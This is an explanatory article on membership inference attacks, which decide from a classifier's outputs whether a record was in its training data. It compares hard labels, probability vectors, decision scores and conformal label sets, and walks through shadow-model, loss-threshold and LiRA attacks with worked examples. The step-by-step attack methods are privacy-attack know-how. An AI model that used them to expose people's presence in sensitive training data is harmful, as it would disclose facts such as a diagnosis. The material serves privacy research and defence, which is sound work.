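# How a model's output format changes what a membership attacker can learn

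## What is membership inference, and what can a classifier return to a query?

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a record the attacker already holds was in a machine-learning model's training data. Membership itself can be sensitive. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that links cancer patients' body measurements to their reaction to a drug. The model predicts only drug reactions, but every training record came from a cancer patient. An attacker who has a victim's measurements and learns that the victim's record was in the training data also learns that the victim was diagnosed with cancer.

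Before this problem was studied in machine learning, genomics researchers had asked whether statistics about a pool of data could reveal that one person's data was in it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) extended the question to models that an attacker can query but not inspect. They used Google's and Amazon's cloud services to train classifiers on 10,000 retail transaction records each. Their attack distinguished members (records in the training data) from non-members with a median accuracy of 94% for Google's models and 74% for Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. On a dataset of Texas hospital discharges, the accuracy was over 70%.

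Shokri and colleagues limit membership inference to what a model's outputs reveal about people in its training data beyond what they reveal about everyone else. They exclude unwelcome inferences that apply equally to both groups, since any useful model permits them. For example, if a model has learned that a visible trait goes with a genetic disease, anyone can apply that correlation to a person with the trait, whether or not that person's record was in the training data.

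Researchers disagree about how often membership discloses anything. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, accept that membership in a dataset of HIV or cancer patients is sensitive. But they argue that an attacker can be sure of a person's confidential attribute only if the training data covers the whole population, in which case membership is no secret. In a partial sample, several people may share the details the attacker knows, so any of them could plausibly deny that a record is theirs. This objection is stronger when the attacker knows only an age and a postcode than when the attacker holds a full medical record, which few other people would match.

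### The membership game

Researchers make the task precise as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, set it out in steps, adapting an earlier version by Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*:

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from a population of records and trains a model on it.
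2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the same population, one that is not in the training set.
3. The challenger hands this record and its true label to the attacker and keeps the coin hidden.
4. The attacker queries the model, on this record and on any others, and may also draw more records from the population.
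5. The attacker guesses heads or tails and wins if the guess matches the coin.

Members and non-members come from the same population so that an attacker can't infer membership from the record alone. Yeom and colleagues apply this more strictly. When the coin lands tails, they draw the record from the whole population, so it may also be in the training set. If they excluded training records from that draw, an attacker could gain a little by knowing which records are common. In a large population the difference is negligible.

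Many attackers use the extra records in step 4 to train shadow models, a technique that Shokri and colleagues introduced. A shadow model imitates the target, but the attacker chose its training data and so knows which records are members. The attacker compares the shadow model's outputs on members and non-members to learn a rule for telling them apart, then applies that rule to the target.

Step 4 also does not specify the output interface, which is what the model returns to a query. The same attacker can do well or badly in the game depending on this interface.

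### Measuring an attack

The simplest measure of an attack's success is accuracy on a balanced set, the share of correct guesses when half the records are members. Yeom and colleagues rescale it into the attacker's *advantage*, which is twice the accuracy minus one, so that blind guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. Advantage also equals the true positive rate (TPR) minus the false positive rate (FPR). The TPR is the share of members that the attacker calls members, and the FPR is the share of non-members that the attacker calls members.

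Most attacks compute a score for each record and call the record a member when the score exceeds a threshold. Each threshold gives a pair of TPR and FPR values, and plotting these pairs gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

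Accuracy, advantage and AUC are all averages, and Carlini and colleagues argue that averages are the wrong way to judge an attack. Their example, in round numbers, compares two attacks on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. Attack A identifies ten members with certainty and labels everyone else a non-member. Attack B labels 5,005 of the members and 4,995 of the non-members as members. Each attack makes 10,010 correct guesses out of 20,000, which gives an accuracy of 50.05%, an advantage of 0.001 and an AUC of 0.5005. But attack A exposes ten people with certainty, while attack B's claim that someone is a member is barely more reliable than a coin toss.

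Carlini and colleagues therefore report the TPR at a very low fixed FPR, such as 0.1%. For example, they trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, until it labelled 92% of new images correctly. They then classed an image as a member if the model's *loss* on it was low. Loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and here it is small when the model gives the true class a high probability. This attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced set, but at an FPR of 0.1% it caught no members. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members.

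A low FPR matters even more when members are rare. If a fraction p of the candidates are members, the share of accusations that are correct is

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

An attack with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of 98% when half the candidates are members, but only 85% when one in ten is. Jebreel and colleagues judge attacks by precision calculated this way. They require 95% when one in ten candidates is a member, arguing that anything less leaves the accused person plausible deniability. That is a reasonable bar for proof, though an insurer might act on much lower precision.

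### Overfitting

The attacker can win only if the model's outputs differ between members and non-members, and they usually differ because the model overfits. Training adjusts a model to lower its loss on the training records. Some of that adjustment captures patterns that hold across the population, and some fits peculiarities of the particular records. Fitting those peculiarities lowers the loss on members but not on non-members. Yeom and colleagues define overfitting as the average loss on fresh records minus the average loss on training records.

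They also proved that if the loss never exceeds some bound B, an attacker who says "non-member" with probability equal to the loss divided by B has an advantage in the game of exactly this gap divided by B. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this becomes the gap attack, which calls a record a member when the model classifies it correctly. Its advantage equals training accuracy minus test accuracy. A model that is right on 100% of its training records and 92% of new ones gives this attacker an advantage of 0.08, or an accuracy of 54%.

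A model may label members and non-members equally well and still assign higher probabilities to the correct labels of members. The two groups then differ in a loss computed from probabilities but not in one computed from labels alone. An attacker who receives only labels cannot compute the probability-based loss, at least not from a single query.

Overfitting is sufficient for an attack but not necessary. Yeom and colleagues showed this with a rigged training algorithm. For each training record, the algorithm uses secret keys to generate several nonsense inputs with random-looking labels, and makes the model return those labels. An accomplice with the keys can regenerate the inputs from any record, query them and check the answers. With k keys and labels of m bits each, a non-member passes the check by luck with probability 2^(−mk), which is about one in a thousand for ten yes-or-no labels.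 The model behaves almost as before on ordinary inputs, so the gap stays small. The attack needs a malicious trainer, so it doesn't show how often honestly trained models leak in this way, but it does show that a small gap doesn't prove privacy. A small average gap also doesn't protect every individual. Jebreel and colleagues, who count a model as non-overfitted when its accuracy gap is at most ten percentage points, acknowledge earlier findings that some records remain vulnerable in such models.

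### From decision scores to a label

A classifier can answer the same query in more or less detail. The documentation for *LogisticRegression*, a linear classifier in the widely used open-source Python library scikit-learn, gives a small example. It trains the classifier on the iris data, a set of measurements of flowers from three species, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and then queries it on the first two flowers, both members of the training set. The documentation prints the hard labels and the full probabilities, and the other rows below follow by arithmetic.

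| Output | First flower | Second flower | How to compute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0 | 0 | Take the class with the highest probability (argmax) |
| Label set | {0, 1} | {0, 1} | Keep the classes with a probability of at least 1% |
| Rounded probabilities | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.97, 0.03, 0.00 | Round each probability to two decimals |
| Full probability vector | 0.982, 0.0182, 0.0000000144 | 0.972, 0.0282, 0.0000000302 | Apply softmax to the decision scores |
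| Decision scores | 3.99, 0, −14.05, plus any constant | 3.54, 0, −13.75, plus any constant | Apply the trained model to the measurements |

Decision scores are real numbers with no fixed range, one per class. In neural networks they usually go by the name of logits. The softmax function turns scores z into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The exponentials make every entry positive, and the division makes the entries sum to 1. Adding the same constant c to all the scores multiplies every exponential by exp(c), which cancels in the division, so scores of 3.99, 0 and −14.05 give exactly the same probabilities as 13.99, 10 and −4.05. The differences between scores can still be recovered, because log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ. The last row of the table uses this identity to recover the scores from the printed probabilities. Softmax therefore discards only the common level of the scores,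 which is one number per query.

With two classes, a model usually computes a single score z, and the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), converts it into the probability p of the positive class. This conversion doesn't lose a constant, since z = log(p / (1 − p)) recovers the score. On a computer, however, rounding prevents this recovery for extreme scores. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, scores of 40 and 50 both give a probability of exactly 1, so an attacker who receives that 1 cannot tell which score produced it.

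Rounding loses far more information. The two flowers are still distinguishable at two decimals, but at one decimal both become 1.0, 0.0, 0.0. A provider can instead return only the top k probabilities. With k = 1, the answer for the first flower is "class 0, 0.982", which keeps the precision of the top probability but hides how the remainder is divided among the other classes.

A label set contains label names but no scores. A provider can build one by applying a cut-off to an ordinary classifier's output, as in the table. Sets also arise in multilabel problems, where one photograph can correctly be labelled both "beach" and "dog". Each label in these problems has its own score and yes-or-no decision, and the probabilities need not sum to 1.

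In the top row of the table, the classifier returns only the winning class. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the argmax is the same for scores and probabilities. The classifier returns the same answer whether the class wins with a probability of 0.51 or 0.99999.

The rows run roughly from least to most detailed, but a later row can lack information that an earlier one has. The hard label shows which label scored highest, while the set {0, 1} does not. Rounding can also hide the top label by creating ties. At one decimal, 0.48 and 0.46 both become 0.5.

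### The three methods in scikit-learn

In scikit-learn, a user can get several of these outputs from one trained model by calling different methods. `predict` returns hard labels, or a yes or no for each label in multilabel problems. `predict_proba` returns the probability vector, with one column per class. `decision_function` returns one decision score per record when there are two classes, and one score per class for each record when there are more. Every classifier must have `predict`, but the other two methods exist only where the type of model supports them.

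Scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* explains that, with two classes, `predict` chooses the positive class when its probability is above 0.5 or its decision score is above 0. In logistic regression these are the same rule, because the sigmoid converts a score of 0 to a probability of 0.5. Logistic regression's decision score is also proportional to the record's signed distance from the boundary between the classes.

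An operator can move the cut-off, however. In an insurance example on the same page, a tuned classifier predicts the class of interest once its probability passes about 0.02. The tuned and untuned versions return the same probabilities but different labels. A hard label thus places a record on one side of a chosen cut-off, which need not be the point where the two classes are equally probable.

scikit-learn's support vector machine classifier, *SVC*, does not derive its labels from its probabilities. If asked for probabilities, it fits them separately by five-fold cross-validation on the training records, and the documentation warns that they may disagree with the labels from `predict`. Version 1.9.0 (scikit-learn, 2026), released on 2 June, deprecates this option in favour of a separate calibration tool, and version 1.11 is due to remove it. Anyone who tests such a model by converting its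 probabilities into labels may be testing different labels from those the model returns.

A model can return little information even in a detailed format. The library's page on thresholds also has an example in which a decision tree of depth two is trained and its probabilities for four records are printed. Only two different vectors appear, roughly (0.94, 0.06) and (0.04, 0.96), because all records that end in the same leaf get the same answer. A tree of that depth has at most four leaves, so it can return at most four different probability vectors, however many decimals the interface shows.

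## How much can each kind of output reveal in principle?

An attacker in the membership game has to decide whether a model trained on a particular record. Suppose someone trained the same kind of model thousands of times, each time on a fresh draw of records, and added the target record to half of the training sets. The probability that these models assign to the record's true class would vary from run to run, but it would usually be higher when the training set included the record. Carlini and colleagues call the models trained with the record "in" models and the others "out" models. The attacker sees one model's output and judges which group the model belongs to.

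Statistics has a standard answer to how best to make such a judgement. For an output o, compute the likelihood ratio

Λ(o) = P(o | member) / P(o | non-member)

and call the record a member if the ratio exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more members at the same false positive rate. (Where many outputs share one ratio, the test may have to choose among them at random.) The ROC curve of this test is the best that the output allows, so it is a precise measure of how much the output can reveal about the record.

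### The data processing inequality

A classifier normally computes its label from its scores, so an attacker who receives the scores can compute the label too and run any label-only attack with the same error rates. The best score-based attack is therefore at least as good as the best label-only attack at every false positive rate. More generally, by the data processing inequality, no calculation on an output can make members and non-members easier to tell apart unless it brings in new information about membership.

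Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, prove a version of it for tests. They study differential privacy, a guarantee, obtained by randomness, that one person's record barely changes the distribution of outputs. Their trade-off function T(P, Q) gives, for each false positive rate, the smallest share of members that a test must miss when outputs follow distribution P for non-members and Q for members. For any processing step Proc, random or not,

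T(Proc(P), Proc(Q)) ≥ T(P, Q).

The statistician David Blackwell proved a converse. If output A allows at least as good a test as output B at every false positive rate, some randomised procedure can turn A into an output with the same distribution as B under both hypotheses. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (Su, 2024) treats the inequality as an axiom that any definition of differential privacy must satisfy.

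The same principle extends from the scores to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning*, Farokhi and Kaafar (2020) use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They point out that a model's answer to a query can carry no more information about membership than its parameters do.

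The inequality ranks two outputs only if one can be calculated from the other. It therefore doesn't rank the hard label against the set {0, 1} in the iris example, and either might reveal more. It also doesn't rank the labels of scikit-learn's support vector classifier against its separately fitted probabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose the correct-class score of a two-class model follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 2 for members and 1 for non-members. The predicted label is correct when the score is positive. The log of the likelihood ratio is the score minus 1.5, so on a balanced set the best rule is to call a record a member when its score is above 1.5, which is right 69.1% of the time.

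An attacker who sees only the label learns whether the score is above 0. The score is above 0 for 97.7% of members and 84.1% of non-members, so the gap attack is right 56.8% of the time.

The difference is larger at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The score attacker raises the threshold to about 4.09 and catches 1.8% of members. The label attacker has no higher threshold to use. If it accused every correctly labelled record, it would wrongly accuse 84.1% of non-members. It therefore has to accuse only about one in 841 of those records, chosen at random, which catches 0.12% of members. If half the candidates are members, about 95% of the score attacker's accusations are correct, compared with 54% of the label attacker's.

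| What the attacker receives | Accuracy on a balanced set | Members caught at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Decision score | 69.1% | 1.8% |
| Full-precision sigmoid of the score | 69.1% | 1.8% |
| Label, cut-off at 0 | 56.8% | 0.12% |
| Label, cut-off at 1.5 | 69.1% | 0.22% |

The sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, so every threshold on the score has an equivalent threshold on the probability that flags exactly the same records as members. For example, a score threshold of 1.5 becomes a probability threshold of 0.818, and 4.09 becomes 0.984.

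The last row shows that a label's weakness depends partly on its cut-off. If the operator moves the cut-off to 1.5, then on a balanced set the labels of records in the positive class separate members from non-members as accurately as the score does. These labels still can't support a confident claim that a particular record is a member, because a score just above 1.5 and a score of 5 produce the same label.

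In this example, a wrong label is stronger evidence of non-membership than a correct label is of membership. With the cut-off at 0, the model mislabels 15.9% of non-members but only 2.3% of members, so a wrong label is about seven times as likely for a non-member as for a member. A correct label is only 1.16 times as likely for a member as for a non-member.

### What the inequality leaves open

The inequality compares the best possible attacks, and a real attack may be much weaker. In the example, a score attacker who sets the threshold at 3.5 is right only 53.0% of the time, less often than the gap attack. Attacks on real models can also fall far short of the best. When Carlini and colleagues ran eight score-based attacks on the same CIFAR-10 task, the share of members caught at a false positive rate of 0.1% ranged from 0.0% to 8.4%. Comparing one score-based attack with one label-only attack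 therefore measures the quality of the attacks as well as how much the outputs reveal.

The attacker doesn't know the two distributions and has to estimate them, usually from shadow models, which is harder when the output is richer. Carlini and colleagues start from the likelihood ratio for the whole trained model, find it intractable, and replace the model with a single number, its loss on the record. This replacement is itself data processing, so it may discard information, but it makes the estimate feasible.

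The comparison also assumes that both attackers make the same queries. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that a label-only attack that measures boundary distance (how far an input must move before its label changes) did at least as well as an earlier attack on the probability vector. On data other than images, a label-only attack with 10,000 queries per record came within four percentage points of the attacks that used probabilities. These results are consistent with the inequality, because many label queries around a record can recover some of what one score would show. An attacker who received scores for all 10,000 queries could still do at least as well as one who received only the labels.

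### Do the other probabilities matter?

An early theoretical result suggests that once an attacker has the true class's probability, it is useless to know how the model divides the remainder among the other classes. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, assume that training produces parameters θ with probability proportional to exp(−total training loss / T), where the "temperature" T measures how random training is. If the attacker also knows the other training records, the log-odds that a record is a member are

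(τ − ℓ) / T + log(λ / (1 − λ)).

Here ℓ is the model's loss on the record, λ is the share of candidates that are members, and τ is roughly the usual loss on this record for models that haven't trained on it. The formula depends on the trained model only through ℓ, so an attacker who can compute the loss from the true class's probability gains nothing from the other probabilities, or even from the parameters.

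The result depends on its assumption about training. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) argues that this assumption fails for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, because it takes discrete steps whose size does not shrink to zero. Under the paper's approximations, the best test depends on the record's loss, the gradient of that loss, and the curvature of the loss around the trained parameters. An attack built on these quantities beat existing attacks in simple settings. So parameters can reveal more than the loss, but this doesn't settle whether the rest of the probability vector can too.

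Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, take up that comparison. Their attacker sends one query, the target record itself, and receives one of the following:

- the full probability vector
- the true class's probability alone
- a label set containing every class whose probability is at least q

The attacker knows the true label, the cut-off q, the data distribution and the training algorithm, and can train enough shadow models to learn both output distributions exactly. By the data processing inequality, the vector reveals at least as much as either the single probability or the label set. The inequality doesn't show which of those two reveals more.

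To get numbers, Zhu and colleagues assume that the vectors follow Dirichlet distributions, a standard family of distributions over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. Three quantities fix their shape:

- *Aleatoric uncertainty*, εₐ, is the chance that an input like this one has some other label. More training data can't reduce it. Models that did not train on the record give its true label a probability of 1 − εₐ on average.
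- *Relative calibration error*, Δ, measures overconfidence on members. Models that did train on the record give its true label (1 + Δ)(1 − εₐ) on average.
- *Epistemic uncertainty*, εₑ, describes how much the output varies with the choice of training set. It usually shrinks as the training set grows.

The main simulations use ten classes, with εₐ = 0.5, Δ = 0.2 and εₑ = 0.25. The true class's probability then averages 0.5 for non-members and 0.6 for members, with a standard deviation of about 0.22 in both groups, so the distributions overlap heavily.

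Zhu and colleagues bound the attacker's advantage by

advantage ≤ √(D(out‖in) + D(in‖out)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio between two distributions. With K classes, the sum under the root for the full vector is

c × [ψ((1 + Δ)(1 − εₐ)/εₑ) − ψ((1 − εₐ)/εₑ) + ψ(εₐ/((K − 1)εₑ)) − ψ((εₐ − Δ(1 − εₐ))/((K − 1)εₑ))],

where c = Δ(1 − εₐ)/εₑ and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Setting K to 2 gives the bound for the true class's probability alone. The following values come from putting numbers into these formulas for ten classes.

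| Setting | Bound, full vector | Bound, true class's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0.2, εₐ = 0.5, εₑ = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Less overconfidence: Δ = 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| More aleatoric uncertainty: εₐ = 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| More epistemic uncertainty: εₑ = 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.37 |

The bounds are loose. In the top row, the best threshold on the true class's probability is about 0.56, and its advantage, calculated directly from the assumed distributions, is only 0.18. With Δ = 0.5 and the other settings unchanged, the bound for the single probability is 1.22, which is uninformative because an advantage cannot exceed 1. Some of this looseness is avoidable, since Farokhi and Kaafar use the same kind of divergence to derive a bound half as large. They state it as a limit on the probability of a correct guess, but their proof limits the advantage.

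The simulations agree with the bounds on the direction of each effect. The attacker's advantage is largest with the vector, smaller with the true class's probability, and smallest with the label set. It rises with overconfidence and falls with either kind of uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues average the advantage over all false positive rates, which equals the AUC minus one half, but they report largely the same pattern at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

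These simulations draw outputs from the assumed Dirichlet distributions, so they test the bounds but not the assumptions. To test the assumptions, Zhu and colleagues trained a small neural network on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and fine-tuned a larger one on the STL-10 image dataset. The Dirichlet curves fitted the true class's probability well. But the fit pooled many images from one class, whereas the theory concerns a single record across many models.

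This matters most for the gap between the vector and the single probability. The analysis assumes that εₑ is the same for members and non-members, so when the true class's parameter goes up, those for the other classes must go down. The remaining probability is then divided more unevenly for members, and this unevenness is the extra information in the vector. If training on a record raised only the true class's parameter, the likelihood ratio would depend on the true class's probability alone, and the rest of the vector would add nothing, as in the result of Sablayrolles and colleagues. A good fit to the true class's probability can't show which assumption is right.

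Non-members are perfectly calibrated on average in this model, so Δ is the relative gap in confidence between members and non-members. The finding that a larger Δ helps the attacker is therefore unsurprising. Zhu and colleagues suggest reducing Δ by temperature scaling, which divides all the decision scores by one constant before the softmax. An attacker who knows the constant can undo the scaling on a full-precision vector, so by the data processing inequality, the best attack on the vector is exactly as strong as before.

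Small training sets increase epistemic uncertainty, which makes a model's outputs less predictable. This makes members safer only if Δ stays fixed, and in practice it usually doesn't. Δ rose when Zhu and colleagues spread 200 training points over more classes, leaving fewer per class, and when they cut the number of examples of one handwritten digit from 2,000 towards 400. Farokhi and Kaafar prove that, under certain regularity conditions, membership information in the parameters shrinks to zero as the training set grows. So the usual advice that more data protects members still holds.

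### Label sets and conformal prediction

Label sets often come from conformal prediction, which chooses the cut-off so that the set contains the true label at a promised rate. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes the common "split" version. The provider sets aside n calibration records that the model did not train on and computes a score s(x, y) for each. The score is high when label y fits input x badly, and can be, for example, 1 minus the probability of y. For coverage of at least 1 − a, the cut-off is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉-th smallest score, and the set for a new input contains every label whose score is at or below the cut-off. With 99 calibration records and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2.

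The guarantee holds regardless of the model's accuracy, provided the new record is exchangeable with the calibration records, meaning that their order carries no information. Training records generally fail this condition because the model has already fitted them. Their prediction sets tend to contain the true label more often than the guaranteed rate, and an attacker can exploit the difference by guessing that a record is a member when its true label is in the set.

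The coverage guarantee limits this simple attack. If at least 90% of non-members have their true label in the set, the attack's false positive rate is at least 90%, so its advantage can't exceed 0.10. The limit doesn't apply to attacks that also use the size of the set or the other labels in it.

In the main setting of Zhu and colleagues, a cut-off of q = 0.2 puts the true label in the set for about 90% of non-members and 96% of members. This is close to an ordinary conformal predictor with 90% coverage, and the simple attack has an advantage of 0.06. At q = 0.6, the figures are 35% and 53%, and the advantage is 0.18, almost the same as with the best threshold on the exact probability. In the simulations, q = 0.6 was also the most revealing cut-off, close to the 0.56 that best separates members from non-members. A set with such a high cut-off can never contain more than one label and is often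 empty, so few providers would want it.

As with the moved cut-off in the normal-score example, the set no longer matches the exact probability at low false positive rates. At a false positive rate of 0.1% in this setting, an attacker can identify about 0.55% of members from the exact probability, but only 0.15% from the set with q = 0.6.

The theoretical bound for label sets is the bound for the probability vector multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. If the set uses a fixed cut-off q strictly between 0 and 1, the factor is 1, so withholding the probabilities doesn't lower the bound, and the evidence that it helps comes from the simulations. The factor falls below 1 if the provider includes labels at random, with each label's chance of inclusion rising smoothly as its probability passes q. More randomness reduces the attacker's advantage towards zero but makes the set less useful.

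*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites Zhu and colleagues as evidence that releasing prediction sets makes attacks more successful. Their experiments compare sets with probabilities, not with a single hard label, so they don't test that claim. Adding a set to the hard label can't weaken the best attack, but replacing the label with a set could weaken or strengthen it.

Conformal sets also put the people in the calibration data at risk, because the cut-off depends on their records. *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that releasing the sets can leak information about those records. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* explains that training the model with differential privacy doesn't protect these records, because they aren't used in training. A provider can add noise to the choice of cut-off instead, but then needs larger sets to keep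 the same coverage.

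## How do attacks use probabilities and decision scores?

To compute the likelihood ratio for a record, an attacker must estimate how the model's probabilities or decision scores are distributed when it is trained with and without that record. Score-based attacks differ mainly in how they estimate these distributions or avoid having to. The best-known attacks date from 2016 to 2021, and their published success rates were measured on models from those years. Success rates were much lower in 2026 tests on better-trained models.

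### Training a classifier to spot members

Shokri and colleagues avoided explicit estimates. They trained a second classifier, the attack model, to tell the probability vectors of members from those of non-members:

1. Train shadow models in the same way as the target, for example through the same cloud service. They used 20 for the retail data and 100 for CIFAR-10.
2. Query each shadow model on its own training records and on an equal number of other records. Mark each returned vector "in" or "out".
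3. Sort the vectors by the true class of the record and train a separate attack model for each class, because the typical vector differs a lot between classes.
4. Query the target on the record and feed the answer to the attack model for the record's true class.

The shadow models need training data that resembles the target's. An attacker without such data can sometimes generate it by querying the target. The attacker starts with a random record, changes a few features at a time, and keeps the changes that raise the probability of a chosen class, stopping when that probability is high. With shadow models trained only on these synthetic records, the reported accuracy against Google's models was 90%, compared with 94% for real data. The search is unlikely to work for high-resolution images because there are too many possible inputs to explore.

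The detailed results give the headline figures of 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon as median precision across classes, and the attack identifies nearly every member. On a balanced set, this means it also wrongly labels about 6% of non-members as members for Google and about 35% for Amazon.

### Thresholds on the loss

Yeom and colleagues proposed an attack that takes much less work. The attacker queries the model once, computes the loss on the true label, and calls the record a member if the loss is below a threshold. For most classifiers the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the true class, so a threshold on the loss is also a threshold on p. They set the threshold to the model's average training loss, which developers often publish.

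The best threshold is the point where the loss or error becomes more likely for a non-member than for a member. For a model that predicts a number, Yeom and colleagues worked this out exactly. Suppose its errors are normal with mean zero, with a standard deviation of σ for members and rσ for non-members. The two curves cross at an error of

rσ × √(2 ln r / (r² − 1)).

If non-members' errors are twice as spread out (r = 2), the attacker should call a record a member when the error is below 1.36σ, which gives an advantage of 0.32.

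On image classifiers, this attack came close to the learned attack of Shokri and colleagues. Its precision on CIFAR-10 was 69%, compared with 72–74% for theirs. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, its precision was 87%, compared with more than 99%. Both attacks identified over 99% of members.

Sablayrolles and colleagues then chose the loss threshold using data whose membership they knew. On CIFAR-10, with the same network design, this attack was right 77.1% of the time, compared with a published 73.9% for the learned attack and 69.4% for the gap attack. They suspect that the learned attack was less accurate because it takes raw probabilities as input and has to approximate the logarithm.

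Their tests on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, also show how much more an attacker can learn from the loss than from the label alone. Against one large network, the gap attack was right 76.3% of the time and the loss threshold 90.4%. When they trained the network with data augmentation, using randomly flipped and heavily cropped copies of its images, the figures fell to 65.4% and 68.0%. The loss threshold lost most of its advantage, although the gap attack still worked fairly well.

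A single threshold treats all records alike, but an easy photograph has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, so its low loss is weak evidence of membership. Sablayrolles and colleagues therefore also tried a separate threshold for each image, estimated from 30 shadow models. This raised accuracy only from 77.1% to 77.6%, and they dropped it for the larger experiments. The value of per-image thresholds became clear only when Carlini and colleagues measured attacks at low false positive rates.

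### The likelihood ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' own attack, LiRA (for "likelihood ratio attack"), goes further and estimates two whole distributions for each record:

1. Train many shadow models on random halves of a dataset, so that each record is in the training data of half the models. They used 256 models for most datasets. The same models serve for every record.
2. Query each shadow model on the target record, take the probability p of the true class, and convert it to log-odds, φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).
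3. Compute the mean and variance of φ among the "in" models, and again among the "out" models.
4. Query the target model and compute its value, φ_obs.
5. Compute the ratio of the two normal densities at that value,

Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ²_out),

and call the record a member if Λ exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the target gives two photographs the same probability, 0.999, which is a φ of 6.9, so a loss threshold would treat them identically. For both photographs, the "in" models average a φ of 7, and all standard deviations are 1. If the "out" models average 4 on the first photograph, this output is about 68 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. If they average 6.5 on the second, it is only 1.08 times as likely.

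The normal curves let the attacker aim for very low false positive rates. A test that only ranks the target's output among those of 256 shadow models can't aim for a rate below 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. A fitted curve extends beyond the observed values, but its accuracy there depends on the true distribution being close to normal.

Attacks use the log-odds transform because probabilities can't exceed 1 and, on easy records, crowd just below it. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 are nearly indistinguishable, and the corresponding losses crowd near zero. The log-odds of these probabilities are 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2, which are evenly spaced, and log-odds have no upper limit. When Carlini and colleagues plotted the outputs of their shadow models, neither the probabilities nor the losses looked normally distributed, but the log-odds roughly did.

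They ran the older attacks on the same models, with these results:

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Caught at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Caught at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Learned attack model | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| Loss threshold per record | 56.3% | 1.7% | 69.1% | 7.4% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

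The per-record threshold has the lowest accuracy here, but it identifies far more members at a low false positive rate than the two attacks above it.

Carlini and colleagues also tested LiRA on CIFAR-10 by adding its components one at a time. The per-record threshold caught 1.7% of members. Using log-odds raised that share to 1.9%, fitting normal curves raised it to 5.6%, and also querying flipped and shifted copies of the image raised it to 8.4%. A version that needs less computation uses only "out" models, which the attacker can train before knowing which records to test. It measures how unusually high φ_obs would be for a non-member, and it caught 7.1%. Log-odds mattered much more in that version, raising the share from 1.3% to 4.7%.

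The attacker doesn't need to copy the target's training set-up exactly. LiRA worked equally well when the shadow models' data didn't overlap with the target's, provided it came from the same population. Against a publicly available network, using shadow models of a somewhat different size lowered the share of members identified from 5% to 4%. Guessing the target's data augmentation wrongly reduced the attack's success the most.

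### The choice of score and numerical precision

Carlini and colleagues ran LiRA on several versions of the score and found that the choice changed its success at low false positive rates by orders of magnitude, while the AUC stayed between 0.68 and 0.72. Raw probabilities and raw losses did badly because normal distributions fit them poorly.

Even the way a computer calculates the log-odds made a difference. Carlini and colleagues compared two formulas that are mathematically equal:

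- log p_y − log(1 − p_y)
- log p_y − log(sum of the probabilities of all the other classes)

When p_y, the probability of the true class y, is very close to 1, rounding destroys most of the digits of 1 − p_y. The small probabilities of the other classes each keep their own digits, so their sum is more accurate. The second formula uses this sum and gave a stronger attack, but it needs the full probability vector. The other probabilities can therefore help an attacker even if, in exact arithmetic, only the true class's probability matters.

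An attacker who receives decision scores can skip the probabilities. In terms of the scores z, the log-odds equal

z_y − log Σ exp(z_j), summed over the other classes j.

The second term is close to the highest of the other scores. Carlini and colleagues found that subtracting that highest score from z_y worked about as well, and they recommend it when scores are available because it is easier to compute accurately.

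### How strong are these attacks in 2026?

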